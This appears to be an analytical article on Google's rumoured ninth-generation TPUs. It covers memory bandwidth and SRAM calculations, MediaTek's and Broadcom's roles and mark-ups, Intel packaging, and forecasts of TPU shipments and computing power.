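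To see what this does for a language model, suppose a model has 160 billion weights of four bits each, which take up 80 gigabytes. Suppose also that the KV cache, the stored context of a conversation, takes up 1 gigabyte. To produce the next token, the chip has to read all the weights and the cache. It can serve many conversations in the same step, and they then share a single reading of the weights, but each conversation still needs its own cache. The highest possible speed is therefore:

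tokens per second for each conversation = bandwidth ÷ (weights + number of conversations × cache size)

The table applies this to a chip with eight stacks, the number in TPU 8i.

| Conversations | Data read for each step | Tokens per second each, at 8 Gb/s per pin | Tokens per second each, at 12 Gb/s per pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 GB | 202 | 303 |
| 40 | 120 GB | 137 | 205 |
| 160 | 240 GB | 68 | 102 |

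When the chip handles 160 conversations at once, each runs at about a third of the speed of a single conversation, but the chip's total output rises from 202 to nearly 11,000 tokens a second at the lower data rate. Real chips are slower because they also spend time on arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. But many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the chip has less to read.

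Faster arithmetic would hardly help with a single conversation. Each weight takes about two operations per token, so the model needs about 320 billion operations per token. At its peak speed, TPU 8i could do those in about 32 microseconds, but it would need 9.4 milliseconds to read the 81 gigabytes, about 300 times as long. Training depends less on memory speed because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight for all of them. HBM4E should therefore help inference more than training, which fits Kuo's description of Triggerfish as a variant with stronger inference.

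The gain over Humufish may be less than 50 percent. The HBM4 standard specifies eight gigabits a second, but memory makers can run HBM4 faster. If Humufish's memory ran at 10, going to 12 would add only 20 percent. Faster memory also uses more power. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung expects HBM4E to use 86 percent more power than HBM3E, the generation before HBM4.

### What could the larger SRAM hold?

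Even three times as much SRAM would hold very little of a large model. TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM and 750 times as much HBM. If Humufish had the same amount of SRAM, Triggerfish would have between 768 and 1,152 megabytes. In the example above, 1,152 megabytes would hold only 1.4 percent of the weights, so keeping that portion on the die permanently would barely reduce how much data the chip reads from HBM.

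The benefit is much larger when Google spreads the model over many chips to make it respond faster. With 64 chips serving one conversation, each chip reads about 1.27 gigabytes per token. A chip with 384 megabytes of SRAM would still have to read about 0.88 gigabytes from HBM, which takes 36 microseconds with eight HBM4E stacks. A chip with 1,152 megabytes would read only about 0.11 gigabytes from HBM, and all its reads, including those from SRAM, would take about 5 microseconds if SRAM is ten times as fast as HBM.

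The chip would need some of its SRAM for intermediate results, so the actual gain would be smaller. Communication between the chips would also start to take up most of the time. Still, the example shows why Kuo links the larger SRAM to "ultra-low-latency" text generation in particular. Google would be using 64 chips to answer a few people very quickly, which makes sense only for work where speed is very valuable.

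Kuo also says the larger SRAM would keep more of the "active working set" (the data a program is currently using) on the TPU. According to Asianet Newsable, Kuo expects this to reduce data movement and make inference more efficient. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model often makes many attempts at the same problem. Every attempt begins with the same prompt, so the chip could keep one copy of that prompt's cache in SRAM and reuse it.

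The KV caches for full conversations are harder to fit in SRAM. Hart (2026), in *Google's TPUs and Software Tackle 75% AI Memory Costs*, writes that TPU 8i keeps KV caches on the chip, but its 384 megabytes of SRAM can hold only small caches or parts of larger ones. Hart also reports that Google's TurboQuant algorithm makes these caches six times smaller without harming the model's answers. A 1-gigabyte cache would then take up about 170 megabytes, so TPU 8i's SRAM could hold two, and a chip with three times the SRAM could hold six. Google could therefore fit more cache data on the chip by compressing it than by tripling the SRAM, and it could do both.

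More SRAM also makes the silicon more expensive. TSMC has reported a density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre for its N2 process. At that density, 384 megabytes would take up about 81 square millimetres, and 1,152 megabytes about 243. The extra 162 square millimetres is nearly a fifth of the largest die a factory can print in one exposure. Google would have to give up some matrix units, add another compute die or start with a fairly small compute die.

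MediaTek's Rick Tsai described a more limited role for SRAM. In remarks TrendForce reported in February 2026, he said training would continue to rely mainly on HBM, inference would use more ordinary DRAM, and SRAM would serve "more selective use cases". He was talking about the industry in general, not a particular TPU.

### Why put a CPU next to the compute die?

AI agents switch between running a model and running ordinary programs. A coding agent, for example, writes code, runs tests, reads the error messages and changes the code. A TPU runs the model, but a CPU has to run the tests, because they consist of varied instructions rather than large matrix multiplications.

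Reinforcement learning repeats this on a huge scale:

1. The model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference.
2. Ordinary programs run the simulated world or the tests and score each attempt.
3. The chips use the scores to update the weights, which is training.
4. The model starts another round with the new weights.

Separate host processors currently do most of the ordinary work. TPU 8t and TPU 8i both use Google's Axion CPUs as hosts, according to Tom's Hardware. Data has to leave the TPU's package, cross the circuit board and sometimes a network, and then come back. A CPU in the same package would have a much shorter and wider connection to the TPU.

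How much time this saves depends on the length of each step. Suppose a model is learning to play a simple simulated game. Each move takes 200 microseconds of model computation and 50 of simulation, and passing data back and forth takes another 100. If a CPU in the package cut those 100 microseconds to 10, each move would take 260 microseconds instead of 350, and the system could play about 35 percent more moves in the same time.

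Saving 90 microseconds would make a negligible difference to the coding agent if it spends 20 seconds writing code and 10 seconds running tests. The tests would finish sooner only if the CPU itself were faster.

Google can also keep a TPU busy during long waits by having it work for other agents. That works well if there are enough other agents, though the waiting agents' caches still take up memory. In reinforcement learning, the last few attempts in a round can hold up the next update, and by then there may be too little other work to keep the TPU busy.

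A CPU die in the package would probably handle short, frequent jobs, such as scheduling work, checking outputs and running small simulations. Larger programs need more cores and a lot of ordinary memory, so they would probably stay on the host. This split would fit Kuo's suggestion that the die may manage the TPU locally.

Google has other ways to reduce the time its chips spend waiting for a CPU. Tom's Hardware reports that TPU 8t can already fetch data from storage without going through its host. The added die would also reduce waiting on tasks that need a processor.

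### Is Google going back to one chip?

FundaAI describes Triggerfish as a single chip for training and inference, only months after Google announced separate chips for the two. Google has used the same design for both before, so TweakTown is wrong to call Triggerfish the first Google TPU designed to do both. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic uses Ironwood mainly for training but also for inference.

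Reinforcement learning is probably the best reason to combine training and inference in one type of chip. If Google generates the attempts on inference chips and updates the weights on training chips, it has to send the new weights to the inference chips after each update. It also has to choose the size of each group. If the attempts get longer, the training chips may sit idle while the inference chips are overloaded. With a single type of chip, Google could move chips from one job to the other as needed.

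A single design would also make it easier to order chips years in advance. Suppose Google ordered a million training chips and a million inference chips, but then needed 20 percent less training and 20 percent more inference. It would have 200,000 spare training chips and 200,000 too few inference chips. If it left the spare chips idle, it would have 1.8 million specialised chips in use. Two million general chips that were 10 percent less efficient at both jobs would do the same amount of work.

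Google could, however, run inference on the spare training chips instead of leaving them idle. If they did this at 70 percent efficiency, the specialised chips would together do the work of 1.94 million. The general design would then be better only if doing both jobs reduced its efficiency by less than 3 percent. Flexibility in ordering is therefore a fairly weak argument for a single chip, unless Google's forecasts are very bad.

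Google also seems to be developing more specialised chips. Liu's *Google in Talks With Marvell to Build New AI Chips for Inference*, published in The Information, cited two people with direct knowledge of the talks who said that one of the planned chips was a TPU built specifically for running models. Google's July agreement with Marvell includes inference accelerators. Tom's Hardware has also reported on a Google server chip, informally called "Frozen v2", that would have part of the Gemini model's architecture built into the silicon. Such a chip would be far less flexible than any existing TPU.

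Triggerfish is therefore more likely to join Google's separate training and inference chips than to replace them. Kuo's description fits this better than FundaAI's does. An inference chip that can also update weights would suit reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs could stay on a chip like TPU 8t, whose pods are more than eight times the size of TPU 8i's.

### Will Intel package Triggerfish?

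No source establishes that Triggerfish will use Intel's EMIB packaging. Kuo's June post, as 凤凰网科技 reports it, doesn't mention packaging. Mujtaba and TweakTown both link EMIB only to Humufish. Ahmad and colleagues expect Google to use EMIB-T in "TPU v9", which could include Triggerfish, but they don't name it.

The design gives some reason to expect Google to use Intel's packaging. Triggerfish reportedly builds on Humufish, and if Google kept the same packaging, its engineers could reuse much of the layout and testing. Intel has also simulated EMIB-T with HBM4E. But the extra die and new memory would require a new package layout anyway, so switching to TSMC's CoWoS-L would take less extra work than if the chip were otherwise unchanged.

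The closest thing to a direct link appeared in November. EconoTimes' *Google’s TPU v10t Roadmap Points to a 512GB HBM5 Design in 2028* (2026) describes an unverified roadmap that lists a "TPU v9t" with HBM4E, TSMC's N2 process and Intel's EMIB-T. The memory matches Triggerfish's. But the "t" suggests a training chip, as in TPU 8t, while Kuo describes Triggerfish as stronger at inference, so the roadmap could easily refer to another chip. EconoTimes doesn't say who made the roadmap, so it would be weak evidence even if the names matched.

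Other reports since June have covered the ninth generation's schedule. In October, 格隆汇's *供应链调查：谷歌TPU v9进度略有延迟* (2026) reported that GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu put the rumoured delay at about three weeks and traced it to a part called "Core A". MediaTek would have to adjust "Core B" and the input/output sections to match.

EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) relays a similar account from Taiwan's Commercial Times, which cited institutional investors and identified Core A as Humufish. If so, Humufish may be the name of one part of the chip, possibly the compute die that Google reportedly develops itself. The investors expected a first tape-out in January 2027, a tape-out of the production design in the second quarter and shipments in the first quarter of 2028.

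These reports don't mention Triggerfish, but a delay to Humufish would probably affect it too if the two chips share a compute design. In June, FundaAI expected Triggerfish to enter production one quarter after Humufish. MediaTek's second AI chip is now due in the first quarter of 2028. If that chip is Humufish and the gap hasn't changed, Triggerfish would follow in about the second quarter.

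## What does MediaTek do for Google, and what does Google save?

MediaTek designs the input/output parts of some TPUs, prepares the chips for manufacture and arranges part of their supply. Google designs the main compute die and, according to analysts, buys the memory itself. The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimates that this arrangement removes a mark-up of 15 to 20 percent, though probably on the memory alone. If a chip contained $5,000 of memory, Google would save $750 to $1,000.

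### Two ways to buy a TPU

In a turnkey contract, the design partner handles nearly everything after the architecture is set. It orders the wafers, buys the HBM, books the packaging and sells Google the finished chips at cost plus a mark-up. Google has bought TPUs from Broadcom this way, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026).

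Only part of the mark-up is profit. The partner may have to pay for parts months before Google pays for the chips, and if it sells only working chips, it bears the cost of the ones that fail.

With MediaTek, Google does more of the work itself. Kuo calls the arrangement "semi-COT". In the chip industry, customer-owned tooling (COT) means that the buyer controls its own chip design and orders the manufacturing directly. On MediaTek's February 2026 earnings call, Rick Tsai called the arrangement a "hybrid" model in which both companies add value (MediaTek, 2026).

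| Job | Turnkey model (Broadcom) | Divided model (MediaTek) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Google | Google |
| Compute die design | Broadcom makes Google's architecture manufacturable | Google, according to Counterpoint and Kuo |
| Input/output parts | Broadcom | MediaTek |
| Wafers for the compute die | Broadcom | MediaTek, though Google has asked about ordering them directly, according to Kuo |
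| HBM | Broadcom | Google, according to Counterpoint |
| Packaging | Broadcom | Unclear; The Information reported that Google itself placed the order with Intel |

The companies haven't published their contracts, so the right-hand column is mostly analysts' opinion. MediaTek said in July that it creates value by "orchestrating" components such as memory and substrates. This is consistent with Counterpoint's account if MediaTek coordinates deliveries of memory that Google pays for.

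MediaTek's main technical contribution is the SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), a circuit that combines many slow signals into a few very fast ones so that data can leave the chip on fewer wires. Peddie (2026) writes in *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets* that MediaTek already designs the SerDes die in Ironwood. Kuo and Counterpoint both say the divided model began with TPU 8t, the training chip, but most accounts of the eighth generation rely on press reports that MediaTek worked on the inference chip. It isn't settled which of the two MediaTek worked on.

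MediaTek may also help Google get wafers. Kuo reports that TSMC prefers to take the orders for Humufish's compute die from MediaTek, which was TSMC's third-largest customer for advanced chips in 2025. If Google ordered fewer TPUs than planned, MediaTek could use some of the wafer capacity for phone chips, so TSMC would be less likely to have idle machines.

MediaTek currently has more reason to move capacity from smartphone chips to AI chips than the reverse. It expected worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by about 15 percent in 2026. When an analyst asked in February whether it could supply more AI chips than planned, Tsai mentioned the company's flexibility to shift supply between its products.

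### How large is the mark-up?

The summary of Counterpoint's report refers to a "15%-20% markup embedded in the Broadcom turnkey model", which sounds like a mark-up on the whole chip. But David Wu, the research associate it quotes, says the design partner applies this mark-up when it buys HBM. The difference matters a lot to the size of the saving. Suppose that the parts of a TPU cost $10,000 and that half of this is memory:

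| | Mark-up on memory only | Mark-up on all parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the marked-up parts | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Saving per chip at 15 percent | $750 | $1,500 |
| Saving per chip at 20 percent | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Saving on 3 million chips | $2.25 billion to $3 billion | $4.5 billion to $6 billion |

The lower figures are more likely to be right, because they follow Wu's explanation and Google still has to pay for MediaTek's own parts and services. Even these are larger than the $1.8 billion that Google might save on 3 million chips by using Intel's packaging.

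A percentage mark-up also costs Google more when memory prices rise. If the price of the memory in each chip rose from $5,000 to $7,000, the partner would collect another $300 to $400 for the same work. Wu says HBM makes up a growing share of the cost of these chips, which gives Google more reason to buy it directly.

Google takes on some costs in return, including financing. If it paid for $5,000 of memory six months before the chip went into service, the financing would cost $150 at 6 percent annual interest.

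Failed packages could cost much more. The lost parts would cost about $200 per working chip at a packaging yield of 98 percent, and about $1,100 at 90 percent. A turnkey partner would include expected losses in its price, but would bear the risk of a worse yield. If Google had planned for 98 percent and Intel achieved only 90, the extra cost of roughly $900 per chip would cancel most or all of the saving on memory.

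### Is MediaTek cheap?

Google's saving doesn't depend on MediaTek accepting low profits. Kuo says MediaTek's mark-up is mostly on the parts it designs itself, and MediaTek's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 supports this.

Blackwood (2026), in *MediaTek’s Q3’26 financial results*, reports that MediaTek expected revenue of NT$210.1 billion to NT$221.8 billion for the quarter, with $2.5 billion (about NT$79 billion) from its first AI chip. It forecast a gross margin of 45 percent for the whole company, compared with 46.3 percent in the third quarter. If its other products kept the third-quarter margin, the margin on the AI chip would be:

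(45% × 216 − 46.3% × 137) ÷ 79 ≈ 43%

The figures after the percentages are revenue in billions of New Taiwan dollars. MediaTek's margin forecast could be off by 1.5 points in either direction, which gives a range of 39 to 47 percent for the AI chip. Reselling memory at a mark-up of 15 to 20 percent would bring in a gross margin of only 13 to 17 percent. MediaTek is therefore probably not reselling much memory at full price, as Counterpoint's account implies. (Chief financial officer David Ku has also said that accounting rules affect the margin, so MediaTek might be recording only a fee for some parts.)

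MediaTek appears to supply more than input/output parts, judging by its revenue per chip. In April, Counterpoint forecast that about 400,000 of the TPUs MediaTek works on would ship in 2026. At revenue of $2 billion to $2.5 billion, that is $5,000 to $6,250 a chip. That probably includes wafers and packaging that MediaTek buys from TSMC, although Counterpoint's forecast may be out of date.

MediaTek also appears to have bought a lot of parts. Its inventory grew by 56 percent in the third quarter, to NT$153.5 billion, or about $4.8 billion. Blackwood thinks MediaTek was preparing for the larger AI chip shipments of the fourth quarter, though the company didn't give a reason.

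Nvidia, Google's biggest competitor, is providing some of the money for this expansion. It invested $3.5 billion in MediaTek, according to *MediaTek targets global AI leadership as Nvidia invests US$3.5 billion* (Liu, 2026). That investment was part of a bond issue that raised $3.9 billion in total, so Alphabet can have contributed at most about $400 million. Nvidia has its own interest in supporting MediaTek because the two companies develop PC chips together and MediaTek can connect custom chips to Nvidia's networking technology. Peddie adds that MediaTek is planning a syndicated loan, which would help it pay for parts while it waits for customers to pay.

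### Google's pressure on prices

According to Kuo, Google recently asked TSMC how much it could save by ordering the wafers for Humufish's compute die directly instead of through MediaTek. He doesn't report TSMC's answer.

The saving would probably be small. Suppose each wafer cost $25,000 and MediaTek added 5 percent for handling the order. On the 60,000 or so wafers that 3 million TPUs might need, Google would save $75 million, or $25 a chip. Kuo doesn't expect a change to matter much to MediaTek's profits either, but he thinks the question shows that Google has gone from being an "easygoing buyer" to being "hard-nosed on cost".

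Ordering directly might also hurt Google, which would have to predict its needs more accurately because it has no phone chips to make with spare wafer capacity. TSMC's preference for MediaTek would also make it harder for Google to get advanced wafers while they are scarce.

Google is nevertheless willing to pay more for a better chip. In his June post, Kuo estimated that Triggerfish would sell for about 30 percent more than Humufish and that MediaTek alone had won the order, according to a 36Kr summary carried by PulseAugur's *Google upgrades TPU v9 chip, Alibaba releases HappyHorse 1.1*. If Humufish sold for $8,000, Triggerfish would sell for $10,400. Much of the difference would cover the cost of making the chip, which has a larger SRAM and an extra die. Triggerfish also uses more expensive memory, but that wouldn't affect MediaTek's price if Google bought the memory separately.

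Whether a 30 percent higher price is good value depends on how Google uses the chip. Google would get about 15 percent more bandwidth per dollar spent on chips if the new memory were 50 percent faster, but 8 percent less if it were only 20 percent faster. The more expensive chip compares better when the cost includes servers, networking and buildings, which Google needs for either chip. If the chip were half of the total cost, a 30 percent higher price would raise the total by only 15 percent, so even memory that was 20 percent faster would give Google more bandwidth per dollar.

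MediaTek also expects to charge more for its second AI chip, which is probably Humufish. On the April call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs said his research suggested a price so much higher than the first chip's that he wondered if he had made a mistake. Tsai didn't give a number, but said MediaTek was adding more value in silicon and packaging and would "have a higher pricing".

### MediaTek's rising forecasts

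MediaTek has raised its forecasts for AI chips several times since October 2025, when Reuters reported a target of $1 billion for 2026.

| Date | Revenue in 2026 | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1 billion | Several billion dollars |
| February 2026 | More than $1 billion | Several billion dollars |
| April 2026 | About $2 billion | 10 to 15 percent of a market of $70 billion to $80 billion |
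| July 2026 | More than $2 billion | 15 to 20 percent of a market of $80 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.5 billion | About $16 billion, or roughly 20 percent of the market |

All of these figures are MediaTek's forecasts, and the company expected almost all of the 2026 revenue to arrive in the fourth quarter. The February, April and July figures are in its transcripts, and EconoTimes and Blackwood report the October ones. Peddie's December article gives a market share of 10 to 15 percent, which MediaTek had already replaced in July.

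In dollars, the April target for 2027 comes to between $7 billion and $12 billion, and the July target to between $12 billion and $16 billion. Less than a year earlier, MediaTek had spoken of "multiple billions". Its total revenue in 2025, mostly from phones and other consumer devices, was $19.1 billion.

The $16 billion is for the first AI chip only, so it doesn't depend on Humufish, Triggerfish or Intel's packaging. MediaTek still needs enough wafers and other parts from its suppliers, and it said in October that it was working with them to get more capacity.

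Intel's packaging becomes important in 2028. *MediaTek’s AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness* (Ansari, 2026) gives analysts' average forecast for MediaTek's AI chip revenue as NT$535 billion in 2027 and NT$1.4 trillion in 2028, or about $17 billion and $44 billion at MediaTek's October exchange rate. The analysts made these forecasts before October's rumours of a delay to the second chip. Part of the 2028 revenue would come from the second customer that MediaTek expects that year, not from Google.

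### What Broadcom keeps

Broadcom's AI chip business remains much larger than MediaTek's. In June, Broadcom forecast AI chip revenue of $16 billion for a single quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier (郑, 2026, *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*). MediaTek expects to earn the same amount from its first AI chip over all of 2027.

Broadcom also expected more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year, which exceeds the $80 billion that MediaTek estimated for the market. MediaTek counts only the part of the market it thinks it could serve, and Broadcom's total may include networking chips. A 20 percent share by MediaTek's measure is therefore a smaller share of all custom AI chips. If Broadcom and MediaTek were the only two suppliers and both met their forecasts, MediaTek would have about 14 percent.

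These are company-wide figures, and Broadcom's custom-chip customers also include Meta and OpenAI. A better indicator of its work for Google is its share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which the TrendForce analyst 龚明德, quoted by 郑, expected to rise from 13 percent in 2025 to 22 percent in 2026, mainly for TPUs. If he is right, Broadcom's TPU business was growing quickly in the year MediaTek's first chip began to ship.

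Broadcom also has stronger disclosed contracts with Google than MediaTek does, covering both future TPUs and rack components. When a JPMorgan analyst asked in April whether MediaTek might sign a similar multi-year deal, Ku replied that "anyone can sign whatever agreement you like" and that investors should judge the company by its revenue.

The rack components give Broadcom another advantage. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said on the same call that some users of these chips, such as Anthropic, want support for complete racks. Ku said MediaTek was discussing this with its customers, but that its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 included only chips.

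Google would gain from keeping both Broadcom and MediaTek even if MediaTek's chips were no cheaper. It can compare their prices and give more of the next generation to whichever makes the better offer. If competition led Broadcom to cut its memory mark-up from 20 to 15 percent, Google would save $250 on each Broadcom chip with $5,000 of memory.

### Competition for the tenth generation

MediaTek may have to share work on the next generation of TPUs with more companies. In August, *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reported that Google's growing list of partners had started a debate about whether Broadcom and MediaTek would lose orders. The headline suggests that MediaTek's role is growing anyway, which is possible if Google is ordering more chips overall.

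AMD is the most surprising name on the list. IT之家's *传闻谷歌找上 AMD，扩展 TPU v10 合作对象* (2026) cites a leaked SemiAnalysis report, which described a market rumour that AMD and Google were developing a tenth-generation TPU together. The TPU would probably be AMD's first custom AI chip. Several outlets repeated the story, but that doesn't make it more reliable if they all relied on the same leak.

The rumoured AMD design would compete quite directly with MediaTek's work. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU* describes a chip that could have CPU cores in the package for reinforcement learning, similar to the extra die analysts expect in Triggerfish. AMD has long experience with server processors, and Google already uses them as hosts in TPU 8tx. If Triggerfish showed that a CPU in the package was useful, AMD would be an obvious choice to design a better one.

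MediaTek's place in another tenth-generation chip is also uncertain. The unverified roadmap that EconoTimes described in November lists a "TPU v10t" with 512 gigabytes of HBM5, TSMC's A14 process and Intel's EMIB-T packaging, on a schedule that runs to the end of 2028. It describes MediaTek's design role only as "potential", so if the roadmap is genuine, Google could keep Intel's packaging and still change its design partner.

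Marvell's July agreement with Google is much better established, because Marvell disclosed it in a filing on August 19. According to 郑, it also covers storage and memory controllers, and Marvell gave Google the right to buy up to 58.97 million Marvell shares at $206.58 each. Google receives most of these rights in 240 steps, one for every $500 million of custom-chip revenue.

The share rights work like a discount. Each step covers about 240,000 shares. If Marvell's shares traded $100 above the agreed price, Google would gain $24 million per step, or nearly 5 percent of the $500 million in revenue each step requires. It would gain nothing if the shares stayed below the agreed price. All 240 steps would require $120 billion of revenue, which is the maximum the agreement allows for, and Google hasn't promised to spend that much. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, told 郑 that Google mainly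 wanted more suppliers to support its growth and was not trying to replace Broadcom.

### Would Samsung make some of the wafers?

In June 2026, a week after The Information's report on Intel, *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners* (Liu, 2026) cited reports that Google also planned to have Samsung fabricate some TPU wafers. Google hasn't confirmed this. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for Intel's packaging, since MediaTek has at least said publicly that it uses EMIB-T.

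Samsung could ease the shortage of advanced wafers, which Intel's packaging can't do. Its yield would have to be good enough, though.

MediaTek could become less valuable to Google as a result. One reason for Google to order through MediaTek is that MediaTek is a large TSMC customer, which would matter less if Samsung made the chips. Samsung also makes HBM, so Google could negotiate for wafers and memory together.

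But Samsung couldn't make the chip from TSMC's design files, because each manufacturer has its own transistors and rules for placing wires. Engineers would have to repeat much of the back-end design and test the chip again. MediaTek could do that work, but Kuo says the company works closely with TSMC, and Google might prefer a partner that knows Samsung's factories better.

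## How many TPUs, and how much computing power?

The 3 million TPUs that Google reportedly ordered through Intel would probably be between a quarter and a third of all the TPUs it gets in 2028. They would need about 3 to 4 gigawatts of electricity. Both figures are rough, because forecasts of Google's total for 2028 run from 7 million to 15 million, and Google hasn't published the power consumption of its ninth-generation chips.

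### The published estimates

The Information reported the order, citing unnamed sources. All the other numbers in the table are analysts' forecasts, several of which come from press reports. Mujtaba's *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer* relays one from Taiwan's Commercial Times. Duprey (2026), in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*, relays the GF Securities forecast, and Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* relays the one by Fubon Research. Three are from the forecasters' own publications: an April release by Counterpoint Research, KGI's *2Q26 results preview* (2026) and DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026). Morgan Stanley appears twice because TrendForce and the news site AIGazine attribute different figures to it.

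| Source | Date | Period | Chips covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, via AIGazine | Not given | 2027 and 2028 | All TPUs | 5 million, then 7 million |
| Counterpoint | April 2026 | 2028 | TPUs developed with MediaTek | Nearly 5 million |
| Commercial Times | Spring 2026 | To the end of 2028 | Humufish | 3.5 million |
| The Information | June 2026 | 2028 | TPUs ordered from Intel | More than 3 million |
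| Morgan Stanley, via TrendForce | Cited in June 2026 | 2027 and 2028 together | All TPUs | Over 6 million |
| Kuo | June 2026 | Lifetime | Humufish | 4 to 5 million |
| Kuo | June 2026 | Not stated | Triggerfish | 1 to 2 million |
| FundaAI | June 2026 | 2027 | All TPUs | 10 to 11 million |
| KGI | July 2026 | 2028 | Humufish | 4 million |
| Fubon | July 2026 | 2028 | TPU v9, possibly all TPUs | 12 to 15 million |
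| GF Securities | August 2026 | 2027 | All TPUs | 8.8 million |
| DIGITIMES | October 2026 | 2027 | Google's high-end chips | 8.0 million |

### Why they disagree

The Humufish estimates are nearly compatible. If Google received 3.5 million in 2028 and another million in 2029, both the Commercial Times and Kuo would be right, and KGI would be only slightly too high. Intel's 3 million would then be most of the Humufish chips made in 2028. TSMC could get any others, or Intel's order could be nearer 4 million, since The Information reported "more than" 3 million. In April, Counterpoint was still examining whether Humufish would depend entirely on EMIB-T.

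Fubon's figure of 12 to 15 million TPUs in one year must cover more than Humufish and Triggerfish, because Kuo's estimates for those two chips add up to only 5 to 7 million. Tom's Hardware describes the whole quantity as TPU v9, but the passage it quotes from Fubon says only that Google plans to have that many TPUs in 2028, the year its TPUs enter the ninth generation. The total probably includes chips from Broadcom and some from the eighth generation. Suppliers may not be able to meet Google's plans.

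Morgan Stanley's two sets of figures probably come from different dates. According to AIGazine, the bank raised its 2027 forecast by about 67 percent, to 5 million TPUs, and its 2028 forecast by about 120 percent, to 7 million. That puts the old forecasts at about 3.0 million and 3.2 million, or 6.2 million together, which matches the "over 6 million" that outlets quoted in June for the same two years. If the outlets were using the old forecasts, they compared Intel's order with a total that Morgan Stanley had already nearly doubled.

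Wafer counts cause a different kind of error. The Commercial Times reported that TSMC would raise its allocation for an eighth-generation TPU from 70,000 wafers to 160,000, enough for 3.2 million chips. That is 20 chips per wafer, which makes sense for the wafers on which TSMC assembles CoWoS packages. Someone who took them for wafers of compute dies, with 100 dies on each and two dies in each TPU, would get 8 million chips. (The 3.2 million are also easy to confuse with Intel's 3 million, but they are a different chip with different packaging.)

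Google's plans also change between forecasts. In the spring, Mujtaba listed a new Broadcom TPU for late 2027. By July, KGI had written that a Broadcom project called Pumafish had been cancelled, and it expected MediaTek's share of Google's business to grow as a result.

Even estimates for 2026 are far apart. GF Securities expects 4.5 million TPUs, while the growth rate that DIGITIMES gives for 2027 implies about 3.4 million. Epoch AI's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65 percent more than in the second, which implies about 485,000 for the second quarter. If Broadcom shipped no more than that in the first quarter, its nine-month total was at most 1.8 million. Google would need another 1.6 million in the fourth quarter to reach the DIGITIMES figure and 2.7 million to reach GF's. Counterpoint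 expected MediaTek's first shipments to add only about 400,000 in 2026. The lower figure is therefore more believable, and forecasts for 2027 and 2028 that start from a higher one may also be too high.

### Intel's share of Google's TPUs

With totals that are actually for 2028, Intel's share is smaller than the half that TrendForce derived from a two-year total:

| Total used for 2028 | Intel's share, at 3 million |
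|---|---|
| 6 million (a two-year total, used by mistake) | 50% |
| 7 million (Morgan Stanley) | 43% |
| 10 million (derived from Counterpoint and KGI) | 30% |
| 12 million (Fubon, low) | 25% |
| 15 million (Fubon, high) | 20% |

The 10 million figure combines two forecasts. Counterpoint expects nearly 5 million TPUs from MediaTek in 2028, and KGI expects MediaTek and Broadcom to split Google's business equally that year. If KGI means an equal split of revenue, the number of chips could be different.

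A total of 7 million now looks too low, because both GF Securities and DIGITIMES expect Google to exceed it in 2027. Fubon's 15 million would require almost everything to go well. A total of 9 to 12 million seems more likely, which would put Intel's share at 25 to 33 percent.

### How much computing power is that?

Google hasn't published Humufish's speed, so the best available guide is TPU 8i, which has 10.1 petaflops at four-bit precision and 288 gigabytes of HBM. Three million of those chips would perform about 30 billion trillion operations a second and have 864 million gigabytes of memory. These estimates are probably low, because Fubon says the ninth generation will have four compute dies per chip and KGI expects Humufish to use TSMC's newer N2 process.

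Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip that was standard for AI in 2023. It compares chips by their top speed at eight-bit precision, which it says suits training better than inference because inference often depends on memory speed. The 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were equal to about 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU. At that rate, Intel's 3 million TPUs would equal 7.5 million H100s. Broadcom would need almost a year to ship that much computing power at its third-quarter pace.

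California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose 3 million TPUs each reached 5 petaflops at eight-bit precision, half of TPU 8i's four-bit speed, and spent 40 percent of their time on useful arithmetic. Together they could do 10^26 operations in under five hours. In practice, Google couldn't use them all for one training run, since the chips would be in many places and also serve other users.

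In the earlier inference example, a model with 160 billion weights handles 160 conversations per chip. TPU 8i's memory is fast enough for each chip to produce at most about 5,700 tokens a second across those conversations. Three million chips could therefore produce up to about a trillion tokens a minute, nearly 50 times the 22 billion a minute that Duprey reports for Google's Gemini models through its programming interface. Google's largest models probably need more computation per token, so the real multiple would be smaller.

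### Would Google overtake Nvidia?

Fubon expects Nvidia to ship 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028, up from 8.2 million in 2026. Intel's 3 million TPUs would be about a quarter of the 2028 figure, while Google's total of 12 to 15 million could match or exceed it.

Google would still be well behind Nvidia in computing power if its chips were no faster than TPU 8i. Nvidia's Vera Rubin R200 has a listed speed of 35 petaflops, so 12.4 million of them would have about three times the computing power of 15 million such TPUs. To match Nvidia, Google would need 29 to 36 petaflops from each ninth-generation TPU, around three times the speed of TPU 8i. A TPU with four large compute dies might come close, but by 2028 Nvidia should also be selling something faster than the R200.

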